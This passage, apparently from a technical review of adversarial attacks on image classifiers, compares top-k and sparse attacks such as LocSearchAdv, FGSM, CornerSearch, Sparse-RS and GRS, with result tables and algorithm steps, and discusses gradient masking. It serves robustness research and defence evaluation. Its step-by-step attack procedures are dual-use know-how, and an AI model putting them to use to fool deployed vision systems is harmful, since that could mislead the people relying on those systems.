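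At such low values, the attacker learns little from the probes. Once p is 0.03, no probe can lower it by more than 0.03, so the choice of pixels depends on very small differences. The attacker can't tell from those differences which pixels would help the second, third or fourth wrong label outrank the true one. The rule for adjusting probe strength may make this worse, because it weakens the probes once p is low. The attack is nearly finished by then at k = 1 but may be far from finished at k = 4.

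Other attacks designed for k = 1 also leave the true label high on the list. *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (2020) reports results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. After a long run of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, the true label was in the top five 87.0% of the time, and its average rank was 2.6. A shorter run, which found larger changes, left it in the top five 50.5% of the time.

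### Choosing pixels by the rank margin

An attacker could instead choose the pixels that lower the rank margin the most. Suppose a network has four labels, the true label is "cat", and k = 2. The attacker can change one more pixel and has measured the effect of changing A or B.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Frog | Rank margin at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30 |
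| After changing A | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 − 0.08 = +0.17 |
| After changing B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 |

An attacker who minimizes the probability of "cat" picks pixel A, which leaves "cat" in second place, while one who minimizes the margin picks pixel B, which puts "cat" third and completes the attack. At k = 1 either pixel would work, because "dog" is already ahead of "cat".

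Reza and colleagues later built a black-box attack around this margin. The attack requires more information than local search does. While the true label is still in the top k, the k-th best wrong label ranks k + 1 overall, outside the list. An attacker who sees scores only for the k listed labels therefore cannot compute the margin, but can still read the true label's probability. The margin can also miss progress. At k = 4, raising the second-best wrong label's score does not by itself change the margin, even if that label still has to overtake the true one.

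Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing particular competitors. They take the usual loss for the true label and subtract the average of the same loss over all labels. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves

average logit − true label's logit.

Raising this quantity pushes every wrong label up equally, however far behind it is. In a dense white-box attack on ResNet-50, with 1,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels, the usual loss and the new one both displaced the true label from first place on every image. The true label's average rank after the attack was 753 with the usual loss and 1,000, the lowest possible, with the new one.

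These results support the distinction between lowering a probability and lowering a rank, but they also limit its importance. The attack reached a rank of 753, far outside any list a user would see, with the usual loss. An attacker who has exact gradients and 20 steps and can change every pixel can often push the true label far down without aiming at its rank. LocSearchAdv has cruder information and changes few pixels, so a poor choice of objective probably hurts it more. The 2016 experiment doesn't show how much of the fall from 97.5% to 59.3% a better objective would have prevented, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried only one.

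### How far the CIFAR-10 figures apply

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an attack at k = 4 succeeds only if four of the nine wrong labels outrank the true one. On ImageNet at k = 5, any five of the 999 wrong labels would be enough, and many of them resemble the true label, which could make the attack easier. But the limit of 750 changed pixels is much tighter on a full-size ImageNet picture. The CIFAR-10 results do not show which effect is stronger.

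The network was also weak by later standards, misclassifying one in six unaltered images. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did not report results for k > 1 on the version with batch normalisation or on VGG, the other design they used at k = 1. They gave one figure for each k, with no repeats from different random starts. With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty, so the decline is not in doubt.

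They also kept the same settings for every k. A search tuned for k = 4 might do better, so the 59.3% should not be read as the most that local search can achieve.

### Forcing a chosen label into first place

For targeted attacks, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan changed the objective to raising the probability of a chosen wrong label. This matches the attack's goal more closely, because any label with a probability above 0.5 must rank first.

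They used each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the target and attacked the images that did not belong to it.

| Target | Images classified as the target after the attack | Pixels changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 71.60% | 6.14% | 0.34 s |
| Airplane | 70.78% | 6.32% | 0.33 s |
| Automobile | 60.56% | 6.70% | 0.31 s |
| Cat | 36.60% | 4.84% | 0.16 s |
| Truck | 32.61% | 5.39% | 0.14 s |
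| Dog | 30.11% | 2.57% | 0.10 s |
| Deer | 29.48% | 4.86% | 0.14 s |
| Horse | 27.40% | 4.32% | 0.11 s |
| Ship | 23.34% | 4.09% | 0.08 s |
| Frog | 20.91% | 4.62% | 0.09 s |

The average over the ten targets is 40.3%. Ordinary mistakes explain little of this, since the classifier would mistakenly put fewer than 2% of the images outside a given class into it on average. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say that some classes, such as "airplane", are easy targets, but they do not explain why. They also do not break the results down by original class, so it is unclear whether, for example, cats account for most of the successes with "dog". Targeted attacks took at most 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary attack at k = 1, which is puzzling because they changed more pixels for every target except "dog".

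An attack that changes far less of the image came close to these results. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel, choosing its position and colour with differential evolution, a method that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. On their Network-in-Network model, they could move an image into 2.3 of the nine other classes on average. The 40.3% for local search corresponds to 3.6 classes, but local search changed between 26 and 69 pixels per image, depending on the target.

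The comparison is rough because Su and colleagues trained their own network and took their images from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle, where some pictures already contain noise or other alterations. On the original test images, their untargeted success rate against Network-in-Network was 35.2%, about half the rate on the Kaggle images.

### Using the altered images on other networks

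An attacker who cannot query the target may be able to query a similar network and hope the altered images fool both. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested this by training several variants of Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, filter sizes and numbers of layers. Between 25% and 43% of the images that fooled the original network also fooled the variants.

The variants were similar to the original network, so the range may be too optimistic for a network of a different design. It may also include images that a variant would have misclassified without any attack, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan do not mention excluding them. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* specifies that the figures are for k = 1 only. Images made for k = 4 have more than twice as many changed pixels on average, and it is unknown whether the extra changes would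 help them fool another network.

Zhang and colleagues later measured how far the true label falls on networks the attacker did not use. They altered CIFAR-10 images with iterative FGSM on a ResNet-50 and tested them on four other networks. With the usual loss, 98.4% to 99.5% of the attacks succeeded at k = 1, and the true label's average rank was between 5.2 and 6.8 out of ten. With their own loss, slightly fewer attacks succeeded at k = 1 (96.1% to 99.1%), but the true label fell further, to an average rank between 6.8 and 8.5.

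## Few pixels against all pixels: local search compared with FGSM

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran most of their experiments at k = 1 so that they could compare local search with FGSM. They trained Network-in-Network and VGG on four sets of small images: CIFAR-10, STL10, MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reported results with and without batch normalisation, except on MNIST, where they gave only results with it. For ImageNet, they used four existing VGG networks without batch normalisation.

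Local search caused more errors than FGSM on 15 of the 18 networks tested. The table shows seven cases, where BN means batch normalisation. The changes and times are averages over successful attacks, and each pair gives local search first and FGSM second.

| Dataset and network | Error before | Error after local search | Error after FGSM | Pixels changed by local search | Mean change per value | Seconds per image |
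|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network, BN | 11.65% | 97.63% | 70.69% | 3.75% | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network, no BN | 16.54% | 97.89% | 93.67% | 3.24% | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, BN | 11.62% | 97.51% | 11.62% | 3.16% | 0.04 / none | 0.78 / none |
| MNIST, Network-in-Network, BN | 0.33% | 91.42% | 1.65% | 2.24% | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.02 |
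| STL10, Network-in-Network, no BN | 35.47% | 52.65% | 87.16% | 1.17% | 0.02 / 0.20 | 6.42 / 0.04 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S, no BN | 58.27% | 93.59% | 85.51% | 0.43% | 0.29 / 1.00 | 12.72 / 4.74 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19, no BN | 46.40% | 72.07% | 85.05% | 0.55% | 0.54 / 1.00 | 73.64 / 23.94 |

Local search did worse than FGSM on VGG-19 on ImageNet and on both STL10 networks without batch normalisation. Assuming that the STL10 images Network-in-Network already misclassified stayed misclassified, local search fooled it on 27% of the others and FGSM on 80%. An STL10 image has nine times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so the limit of 750 changed pixels is only 8% of an STL10 image, compared with 73% of a CIFAR-10 image. On the STL10 networks with batch normalisation, local search did only slightly better than on those without it, at 58% and 66% error, but FGSM did much worse.

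### Which change is smaller

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan concluded that local search fools more images than FGSM while adding less noise, but whether it adds less noise depends on the norm. On CIFAR-10, against Network-in-Network without batch normalisation, local search changed 3.24% of an image's 3,072 pixel values, or about 100. The mean change of 0.04 is averaged over all 3,072 values, so the total change is 0.04 × 3,072 ≈ 123, or about 1.2 for each changed value.

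When a fixed total change is spread over a fixed number of values, its L2 size is smallest if every value changes by the same amount. The L2 size for local search is therefore at least 1.2 × √100 ≈ 12. FGSM changes all 3,072 values by 0.2, so its L2 size is 0.2 × √3,072 ≈ 11.

| Measure | Local search | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 33 | 1,024 |
| Total change (L1) | 123 | 614 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | at least 12 | 11 |
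| Largest change (L-infinity) | at least 1.2 | 0.2 |

These are estimates from averages, and each attack's average covers only the images on which it succeeded. The reported 0.04 is also rounded and could be anything from 0.035 to 0.045, which puts the minimum L2 size for local search between 10.8 and 13.9. The two attacks' perturbations are therefore about the same size in L2. Local search's are clearly smaller in L0 and L1, and FGSM's are clearly smaller in L-infinity.

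On ImageNet, FGSM's perturbation is also much smaller in L2. For VGG CNN-S, the same calculation gives an L2 size of about 390 for FGSM and at least 1,700 for local search. Local search still has the smaller L1 size, at about 44,000 compared with about 151,000 for FGSM.

The ImageNet figures also show how small FGSM's step was. On VGG-19, local search altered 0.55% of the pixels and produced a mean change of 0.54 across all values, or about 98 per changed value. Local search cannot change a value by more than the width of the valid range, so the range must have been at least about 98 wide, and was probably the usual 0 to 255. On that scale, FGSM's step of 1 is the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. A person could not see it, but could easily see a few hundred pixels that each changed by about 98.

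### One step of a fixed size

Both versions of the paper used an FGSM step size of ε = 0.2 on the smaller images. The 2017 text appears to say ε = 0.25, but the 5 is a footnote mark. The table in that version gives a mean change of 0.20, which for FGSM should equal the step, and the other version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, has footnote 12 in the same place.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan started FGSM with a step of 0.07 and raised it until FGSM began to compete with local search. At 0.1, FGSM produced about 10% fewer adversarial images on CIFAR-10 with Network-in-Network. Halving the step halves the change in every norm except L0, so the L2 change at 0.1 would have been about 5.5, less than half the minimum for local search. An attacker who wanted a small L2 change might reasonably accept the lower success rate.

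FGSM also used the same step size for every image, whereas local search stopped as soon as it succeeded, so easy images lowered local search's average change. A fairer test would have looked for the smallest successful FGSM step for each image.

The FGSM step of 0.2 was probably far too small on MNIST. Local search changed 2.24% of the pixels there, and the mean change over all pixels was 0.20. That is about 9 per changed value, so the valid range was at least about 9 wide, and a step of 0.2 was at most about 2% of it. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 25% of the range on MNIST and raised the error of a maxout neural network to 89.4%. The 1.65% in the table is therefore weak evidence of what FGSM can do on MNIST.

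The comparison probably favoured FGSM in one respect, because local search always had to produce a valid image and FGSM apparently did not. FGSM's reported mean change equals its step on every dataset, which suggests that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did not clip its images to the valid range. On MNIST, for example, clipping would have cancelled many of the changes to the black backgrounds and so lowered the mean.

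The comparison also ran FGSM once for every possible label and kept the best result, which may be why FGSM took several seconds on ImageNet. The extra runs probably helped little, because in the formula as printed, a step computed for a wrong label makes that label less likely, which tends to raise the true label's probability. Reversing the sign would have made each run a targeted attack towards a wrong label.

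A bigger problem is that FGSM takes only one step, while local search can run for 150 rounds and check the result after each. Carlini and Wagner describe an iterative version of FGSM that takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time and keeps the total change within ε. On CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, FGSM could have taken about 29 steps in the time local search needed for one image.

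One large step works less well than many small ones because the gradient describes the network only near the original image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that FGSM's error rate on ImageNet stayed at around 63–69% for steps from 2 to 32, presumably on a 0–255 scale. Tursynbek and colleagues likewise could not reach a fooling rate of 100% even with very large steps. An attack that can change the image without limit should always succeed, so a rate below 100% is a failure of the attack rather than evidence that the network is robust.

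The usual iterative version today is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which often starts from a random point near the original image. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still describes FGSM as an important baseline because it is simple and needs little computation, but treats PGD as the stronger reference. The 2016–2017 comparison therefore shows how local search performs against a fast, weak dense attack, and it can't establish that changing few pixels works better than changing all of them. (Researchers have since developed stronger sparse attacks too.)

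### Complete failure on some networks

FGSM failed on every image against all four VGG networks with batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, the network classified about 8,800 test images correctly before the attack and still classified all of them correctly afterwards. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan did not explain these failures specifically, but they noted that networks with batch normalisation seemed somewhat more resilient in general, and suggested that this was probably because batch normalisation has a regularising effect.

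Later evidence suggests instead that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without it and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of an eight-layer VGG network to 52.9% without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it. On ImageNet, VGG-19 kept the true label in its top five for 34.2% of images without batch normalisation and 24.5% with it.

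Random noise alone lowered the accuracy of the batch-normalised CIFAR-10 network from 88.7% to 73%. The noise was probably stronger than FGSM's step of 0.2, but even a much weaker change should fool a network on a few of 8,800 images. The most likely explanation for the 2016 result is that FGSM left the images unchanged, which happens when every entry of the gradient is zero.

A network can be easy to fool even when its gradient is zero or otherwise gives the attacker no useful direction, a problem called gradient masking. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found it in ordinary networks they trained to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image of a mark, the network's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which softmax turned into probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with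 respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the correct answer, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the gradient for every pixel was also zero.

Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers. The 2016 failures may be an earlier case, but rounding is unlikely to explain all of them. A CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies 11.62% of test images is probably unsure about many of the others, and their gradients would not round to zero. A programming fault affecting the batch-normalised VGG networks seems a more likely cause of the CIFAR-10 failures. On MNIST, where VGG misclassified only 0.44% of images before the attack, rounding and the very small step are both plausible causes.

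The difference in access is another reason to distrust these results. An attacker with white-box access can also submit images and read the scores, so they could run local search as well. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one therefore suggests that the white-box attack is using its extra information badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed this among five warning signs of masked gradients. The other signs are that:

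- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones,
- attacks with no limit on the change fail to reach 100% success,
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss,
- allowing larger changes does not increase success.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

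A defence can mask gradients without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one that adds random noise inside the network and gets most of its apparent robustness from masked gradients. Comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't is still a standard check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses it on a range of classifiers and finds masking in one type.

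The CIFAR-10 results without batch normalisation are probably the most reliable part of the 2016–2017 comparison. Local search scored 97.89% against 93.67% for FGSM on Network-in-Network, and 97.98% against 90.93% on VGG. Local search's lead of 27 percentage points on Network-in-Network with batch normalisation may be due more to a problem with FGSM than to the strength of local search.

### An FGSM for longer lists

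Although Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan knew of no straightforward extension of FGSM to k > 1, replacing the loss with the negative of the rank margin gives one:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ(s[k] − s(true))).

The attacker runs the network once to find which wrong label is in k-th place, then takes the usual FGSM step but replaces the loss with that label's logit minus the true label's. This needs one gradient, as ordinary FGSM does. The attacker then has to recalculate the ranking, because a different wrong label may now be in k-th place.

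Zhang and colleagues calculated that the usual loss pushes each wrong label up in proportion to its probability. The rank-margin loss puts all the weight on the label in k-th place, however small its probability.

With only two labels and k = 1, ordinary FGSM and the rank-margin version move the pixels in the same direction, because there is only one wrong label to push up. The exception is when that label's probability rounds to zero. Ordinary FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, while the rank-margin version can still move the pixels because it doesn't use softmax.

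Mahmood and colleagues tested this margin on their ballot classifiers with an iterative attack. They trained a ResNet-20, a small version of the widely used ResNet design, only on clearly empty and clearly filled bubbles. When the attack tried to increase the usual loss, it never fooled the classifier, even when each pixel could take any value from black to white. The same attack with the same limit succeeded on every image when it tried to increase the difference between the logits instead.

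For k > 1, a single step can still fail when a better one of the same size exists. Take a network with three labels, a true label and two wrong ones, A and B, and let k = 2, so both wrong labels must outrank the true one. Suppose that A's logit is 0.2 below the true label's and B's is 0.4 below. The image has three pixels, each of which can move by at most 0.1, and the logits depend on them linearly:

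- The gradient of A's logit minus the true label's is (−4, 2, 2).
- The gradient of B's logit minus the true label's is (1, 3, 3).

B is in second place among the wrong labels, so the rank-margin version follows B's gradient and raises all three pixels.

| Change to the pixels | A minus true | B minus true | Place of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.2 | −0.4 | first |
| (+0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | −0.2 | +0.3 | second |
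| (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1) | +0.6 | +0.1 | third |

The attack raises B well above the true label but leaves A where it was, so the true label stays in the top two. Lowering the first pixel would have raised B less, but still above the true label, and would also have raised A. Ordinary FGSM would have found this change, because A and B start with similar probabilities and A's gradient is much steeper in the first pixel. So the rank-margin version is not always better than ordinary FGSM for a single step. Its advantage is greatest when one wrong label is far more probable than the wrong label in k-th place.

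This conflict cannot occur with two labels. In that case, if the logits are linear, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that with more classes, usually no single change lines up with the weights of every class. The larger k is, the more labels a single change has to raise above the true one.

Taking several steps partly solves the problem. After the first step in the example, A ranks second among the wrong labels, so the next step would follow A's gradient and lower the first pixel. The attack can still be slow if the label in k-th place keeps changing and each step partly undoes the last. An attacker can avoid this by considering all k leading wrong labels at every step, as Tursynbek and colleagues later did.

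## Sparse attacks after local search: CornerSearch, Sparse-RS and their successors

LocSearchAdv tests a pixel with one value, then sets it to another and keeps the change whether or not it helped. Most later sparse attacks set pixels to extreme but valid colours and measure the effect of the change they actually make. The papers on these attacks use k for the number of pixels an attacker may change, but here that number is b, and k is the length of the list. Every result below is for k = 1.

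### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to fool a network with as few pixels as possible. Their black-box attack, CornerSearch, measures every extreme change to a single pixel and then combines the most damaging ones:

1. For each pixel, make eight copies of the image, one for each colour whose red, green and blue values are all either 0 or 1. For a greyscale image, make two copies, with the pixel black or white.
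2. Submit all the copies. If one of them fools the network, stop.
3. For each wrong label, rank the single changes by how high that label's logit ends up relative to the true label's. Make one more ranking using whichever wrong label scores highest.
4. Draw b changes at random from the top N of a ranking, apply them together and submit the result. Repeat this many times for every ranking.
5. Start with b = 2 and add one pixel at a time until the network is fooled or b reaches a limit.

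Higher-ranked changes are more likely to be drawn. The change ranked i-th is drawn with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so with N = 100 the first change has a probability of 1.99% and the hundredth 0.01%.

No draw builds on an earlier one, so a bad early choice cannot trap the search. But the method assumes that changes that do damage separately also do damage together. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives some support for this. It reports that the sum of the separate effects of adding one changed pixel and removing another correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both. Fifty changes made at once could interact more than these two did.

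The first phase takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein then drew 1,000 combinations for each of ten rankings, which takes 10,000 queries for each value of b. An attack that reaches their limit of b = 50 therefore takes about 498,000 queries. On a 224 × 224 image, the first phase alone takes 401,408 queries.

The CornerSearch paper compares its attack with several others, including LocSearchAdv, the Pointwise Attack and SparseFool. The Pointwise Attack is a black-box method that starts from an altered image that already fools the classifier, then undoes as many of the changes as it can while the image still fools it. SparseFool is a white-box method that keeps the L1 norm of the perturbation small.

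| | LocSearchAdv | Pointwise Attack | SparseFool | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: success rate | 97.32% | 100% | 100% | 99.56% |
| CIFAR-10: mean pixels changed | 38.4 | 4.63 | 16.10 | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-10: seconds per image | 0.7 | 22 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| MNIST: success rate | 91.39% | 92.35% | 100% | 97.38% |
| MNIST: mean pixels changed | 17.56 | 8.82 | 19.44 | 9.21 |
| MNIST: seconds per image | 0.6 | 21 | 2.5 | 9.8 |

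The comparison with LocSearchAdv is indirect because Croce and Hein could not obtain its code or networks. They took its results from the 2016 paper and ran the other attacks on a Network-in-Network they had trained themselves. The different network is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference in the number of pixels changed on CIFAR-10, but the attacks' different aims explain part of it. LocSearchAdv changes five pixels per round, so it cannot succeed with fewer, whereas CornerSearch needed two or fewer on at least half the images.

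CornerSearch scales badly. Croce and Hein tested it on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. It fooled the network on 93% of 89 images, changing a median of 50 pixels and taking 953 seconds per image. SparseFool fooled the network on all 89 images and took only 17 seconds per image, but it changed a median of 101 pixels.

### Projected gradient descent with a pixel limit

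The same paper adapts PGD, the iterative successor of FGSM, to a limit of b changed pixels. The resulting white-box attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step that may change every pixel, then projects the result onto the nearest valid image that differs from the original in at most b pixels.

To find that image, the attacker clips every pixel to the valid range and works out what would be gained by keeping its change:

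gain = |y − x|² − |y − z|²,

where x is the pixel's original value, y its value after the gradient step and z the clipped value. The attacker keeps the b pixels with the largest gains and resets the others. Suppose the step moves one grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.9. Clipping cuts the first back to 1.0, so its gain is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The second has a gain of 0.16, and with b = 1 the attacker would keep the second, although the step moved it less.

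PGD₀ took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker must rerun it for each value of b. With 100 pixels on Restricted ImageNet, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

Pixels with extreme colours are easy to see, so Croce and Hein also made versions of both attacks that limit visibility. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then do the same vertically. They define σ as the square root of the smaller result. The attacker may multiply the value by anything between 1 − κσ and 1 + κσ, where κ sets how strict the limit is. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.04, σ is 0.2, and with κ = 0.4 the value may change by at most 8%. In a plain blue sky σ is zero, so the attacker cannot change anything. σ is also zero along a straight vertical or horizontal edge, because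 the colour does not vary in one of the two directions.

This limit makes the attack much harder. With 100 pixels and κ = 0.4, the PGD version reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 88% to 27.6%, and the CornerSearch version to 52.4%. Without the limit, CornerSearch reduced it to 2.2% with ten pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a more recent attack that also controls the change to each pixel.

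### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped the expensive first phase. Their black-box attack fixes b in advance and uses all b pixels from the start:

1. Pick b pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Swap some of them for other random pixels, also with random extreme colours, and submit the image.
3. Keep the swap if it lowers the rank margin at k = 1, computed from logits. Otherwise undo it.
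4. Stop when the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Each swap uses one query. The number of pixels per swap shrinks over time, from about eight to one with b = 50 and 10,000 queries. Large swaps make quick progress early, while small ones are better for refining a set of pixels that nearly works.

The test in step 3 can greatly reduce the number of steps an attack needs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified model of a CIFAR-10 image in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels must include ten useful ones to succeed. An attacker who swaps pixels at random and keeps only the improvements needs about 300 steps on average, while one who accepts every step without knowing which pixels are useful succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps.

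Croce and colleagues attacked two ordinary ImageNet networks, VGG-16 with batch normalisation and ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The other attacks in the table are ADMM, a black-box attack, and PGD₀ and JSMA, two white-box attacks that they converted to black-box attacks by estimating gradients from queries. JSMA changes the pixels with the largest gradients. The figures come from the appendix to the extended version, *Sparse-RS* (2020).

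| Network and pixel limit | ADMM | JSMA, estimated gradients | PGD₀, estimated gradients | Sparse-RS | Sparse-RS queries, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, b = 50 | 8.3% | 33.5% | 49.1% | 97.6% | 737 / 88 |
| ResNet-50, b = 50 | 8.8% | 29.0% | 38.0% | 94.6% | 1,176 / 150 |
| VGG, b = 150 | 16.9% | 58.8% | 68.1% | 100% | 171 / 25 |
| ResNet-50, b = 150 | 14.2% | 49.4% | 59.4% | 100% | 359 / 49 |

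The mean query counts appear to include each failure as 10,000 queries. If so, successful 50-pixel attacks on VGG took about 510 queries on average. LocSearchAdv changed 216 pixels on a different VGG network and used up to about 30,600 queries per success.

Sparse-RS also did better than white-box attacks. With b = 50, it raised the error to 98.2% on VGG and 95.8% on ResNet-50, while PGD₀ with exact gradients reached 87.0% and 81.2%. CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0% on a smaller sample, with 600,000 queries per image. As with FGSM, losing to a black-box attack suggests that PGD₀ uses its gradients badly. Croce and colleagues blame the pixel limit, because an attacker must either change a pixel or leave it alone, and gradient methods work best when they can move gradually between options.

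Targeted attacks took more queries. When allowed to change 150 pixels and make up to 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS forced a randomly chosen label into first place for 98.2% of images on VGG (median 4,914 queries) and 95.6% on ResNet-50 (median 6,960 queries).

### Better use of gradients, 2024–2026

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives every pixel a continuous score to avoid directly optimizing the all-or-nothing choice of which pixels to change. It changes the b pixels with the highest scores and uses gradients to update both the scores and the colours. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps, it resets the scores at random.

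Zhong and Liu tested Sparse-PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small dense changes, with b = 20. The network's accuracy fell to 26.7% under CornerSearch, 25.2% under PGD₀, 9.0% under the better of two Sparse-PGD variants and 6.1% under Sparse-RS. Because the attacks fail on different images, they combined both variants with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which lowered the accuracy to 5.3%.

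Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, set no limit in advance and looked for the smallest number of changes that works. The obstacle is that L0 has no useful gradient, since it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes. They replaced it with a smooth approximation, in which a change of size v counts as

v²/(v² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

This σ is unrelated to the visibility limit. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to reduce this count plus a loss that is zero once the network is fooled. It then resets every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises while the image fools the network and falls while it does not, so the attack removes changes until the image stops fooling the network, then restores some.

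On ImageNet with ResNet-18, σ-zero changed a median of 5 colour values (each pixel has three) and took 1.2 seconds per image. The closest rival changed 7 and took 232 seconds. These medians seem to include images that the network already misclassified, which need no changes. With at most 100 changed values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, Sparse-PGD on 95.4% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%, though Sparse-RS was limited to 2,000 queries, a fifth of what Croce and colleagues had allowed.

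*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the attacks at 10,000 steps or queries each and introduces the strongest single attack of the group, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS is a white-box version of Sparse-RS that uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try but still accepts only those that lower the margin.

GRS converts the gradient's prediction for each pixel into a standardised score z and draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T). For pixels to add, T = 4, so a pixel two standard deviations ahead of another is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn. For pixels to remove, T = 1 and the ratio is 7.4. T is lower for removals because the gradient predicts their effects better. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. The signs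 of the gradient then determine which extreme colour each new pixel takes. GRS does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of untried pixels.

The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Network and pixel limit | PGD₀ | σ-zero | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, better variant | GRS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
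|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18, b = 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18, b = 20 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, b = 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT, b = 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 30.5 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

This comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage, because σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, while the table reports the number of changed pixels. Three changed values may lie in one pixel or be spread across as many as three. The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, and the better attack depends on whether the attacker has to limit changed pixels or changed colour values.

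GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on 8 of 18 main settings, level with it on 9 and weaker on 1. If a gradient calculation counts as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of up to 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble and 10,000 for Sparse-RS. On CIFAR-10 it took about 0.15 seconds per image. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, it left 17.2% of images correctly classified with 20 changed pixels (0.04% of the image), 3.3% with 50 and 0.9% with 100.

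Without gradients, an attacker must use methods closer to Sparse-RS. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper about a defence, treats BruSLeAttack (2024) as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks. *GreedyPixel* (2025) compares its pixel-by-pixel attack with BruSLeAttack, but also tests it with each change limited to 4/255, where it competes with dense attacks. In the 2026 comparison, GreedyPixel was a weak sparse attack even when guided by gradients. With 50 pixels, it left ResNet-50 still classifying 42.2% of images correctly.

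### Replacing the loss for longer lists

In the tests of CornerSearch, PGD₀, Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD, σ-zero and GRS, an attack counts as successful once the true label loses first place, so the tests cover only k = 1. The changes below, which would adapt these attacks to k > 1, are derived from the definition of the rank margin, not from experiments.

Sparse-RS needs the smallest change. It already minimises the rank margin at k = 1, so for a list of length k the attacker uses

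s(true) − s[k]

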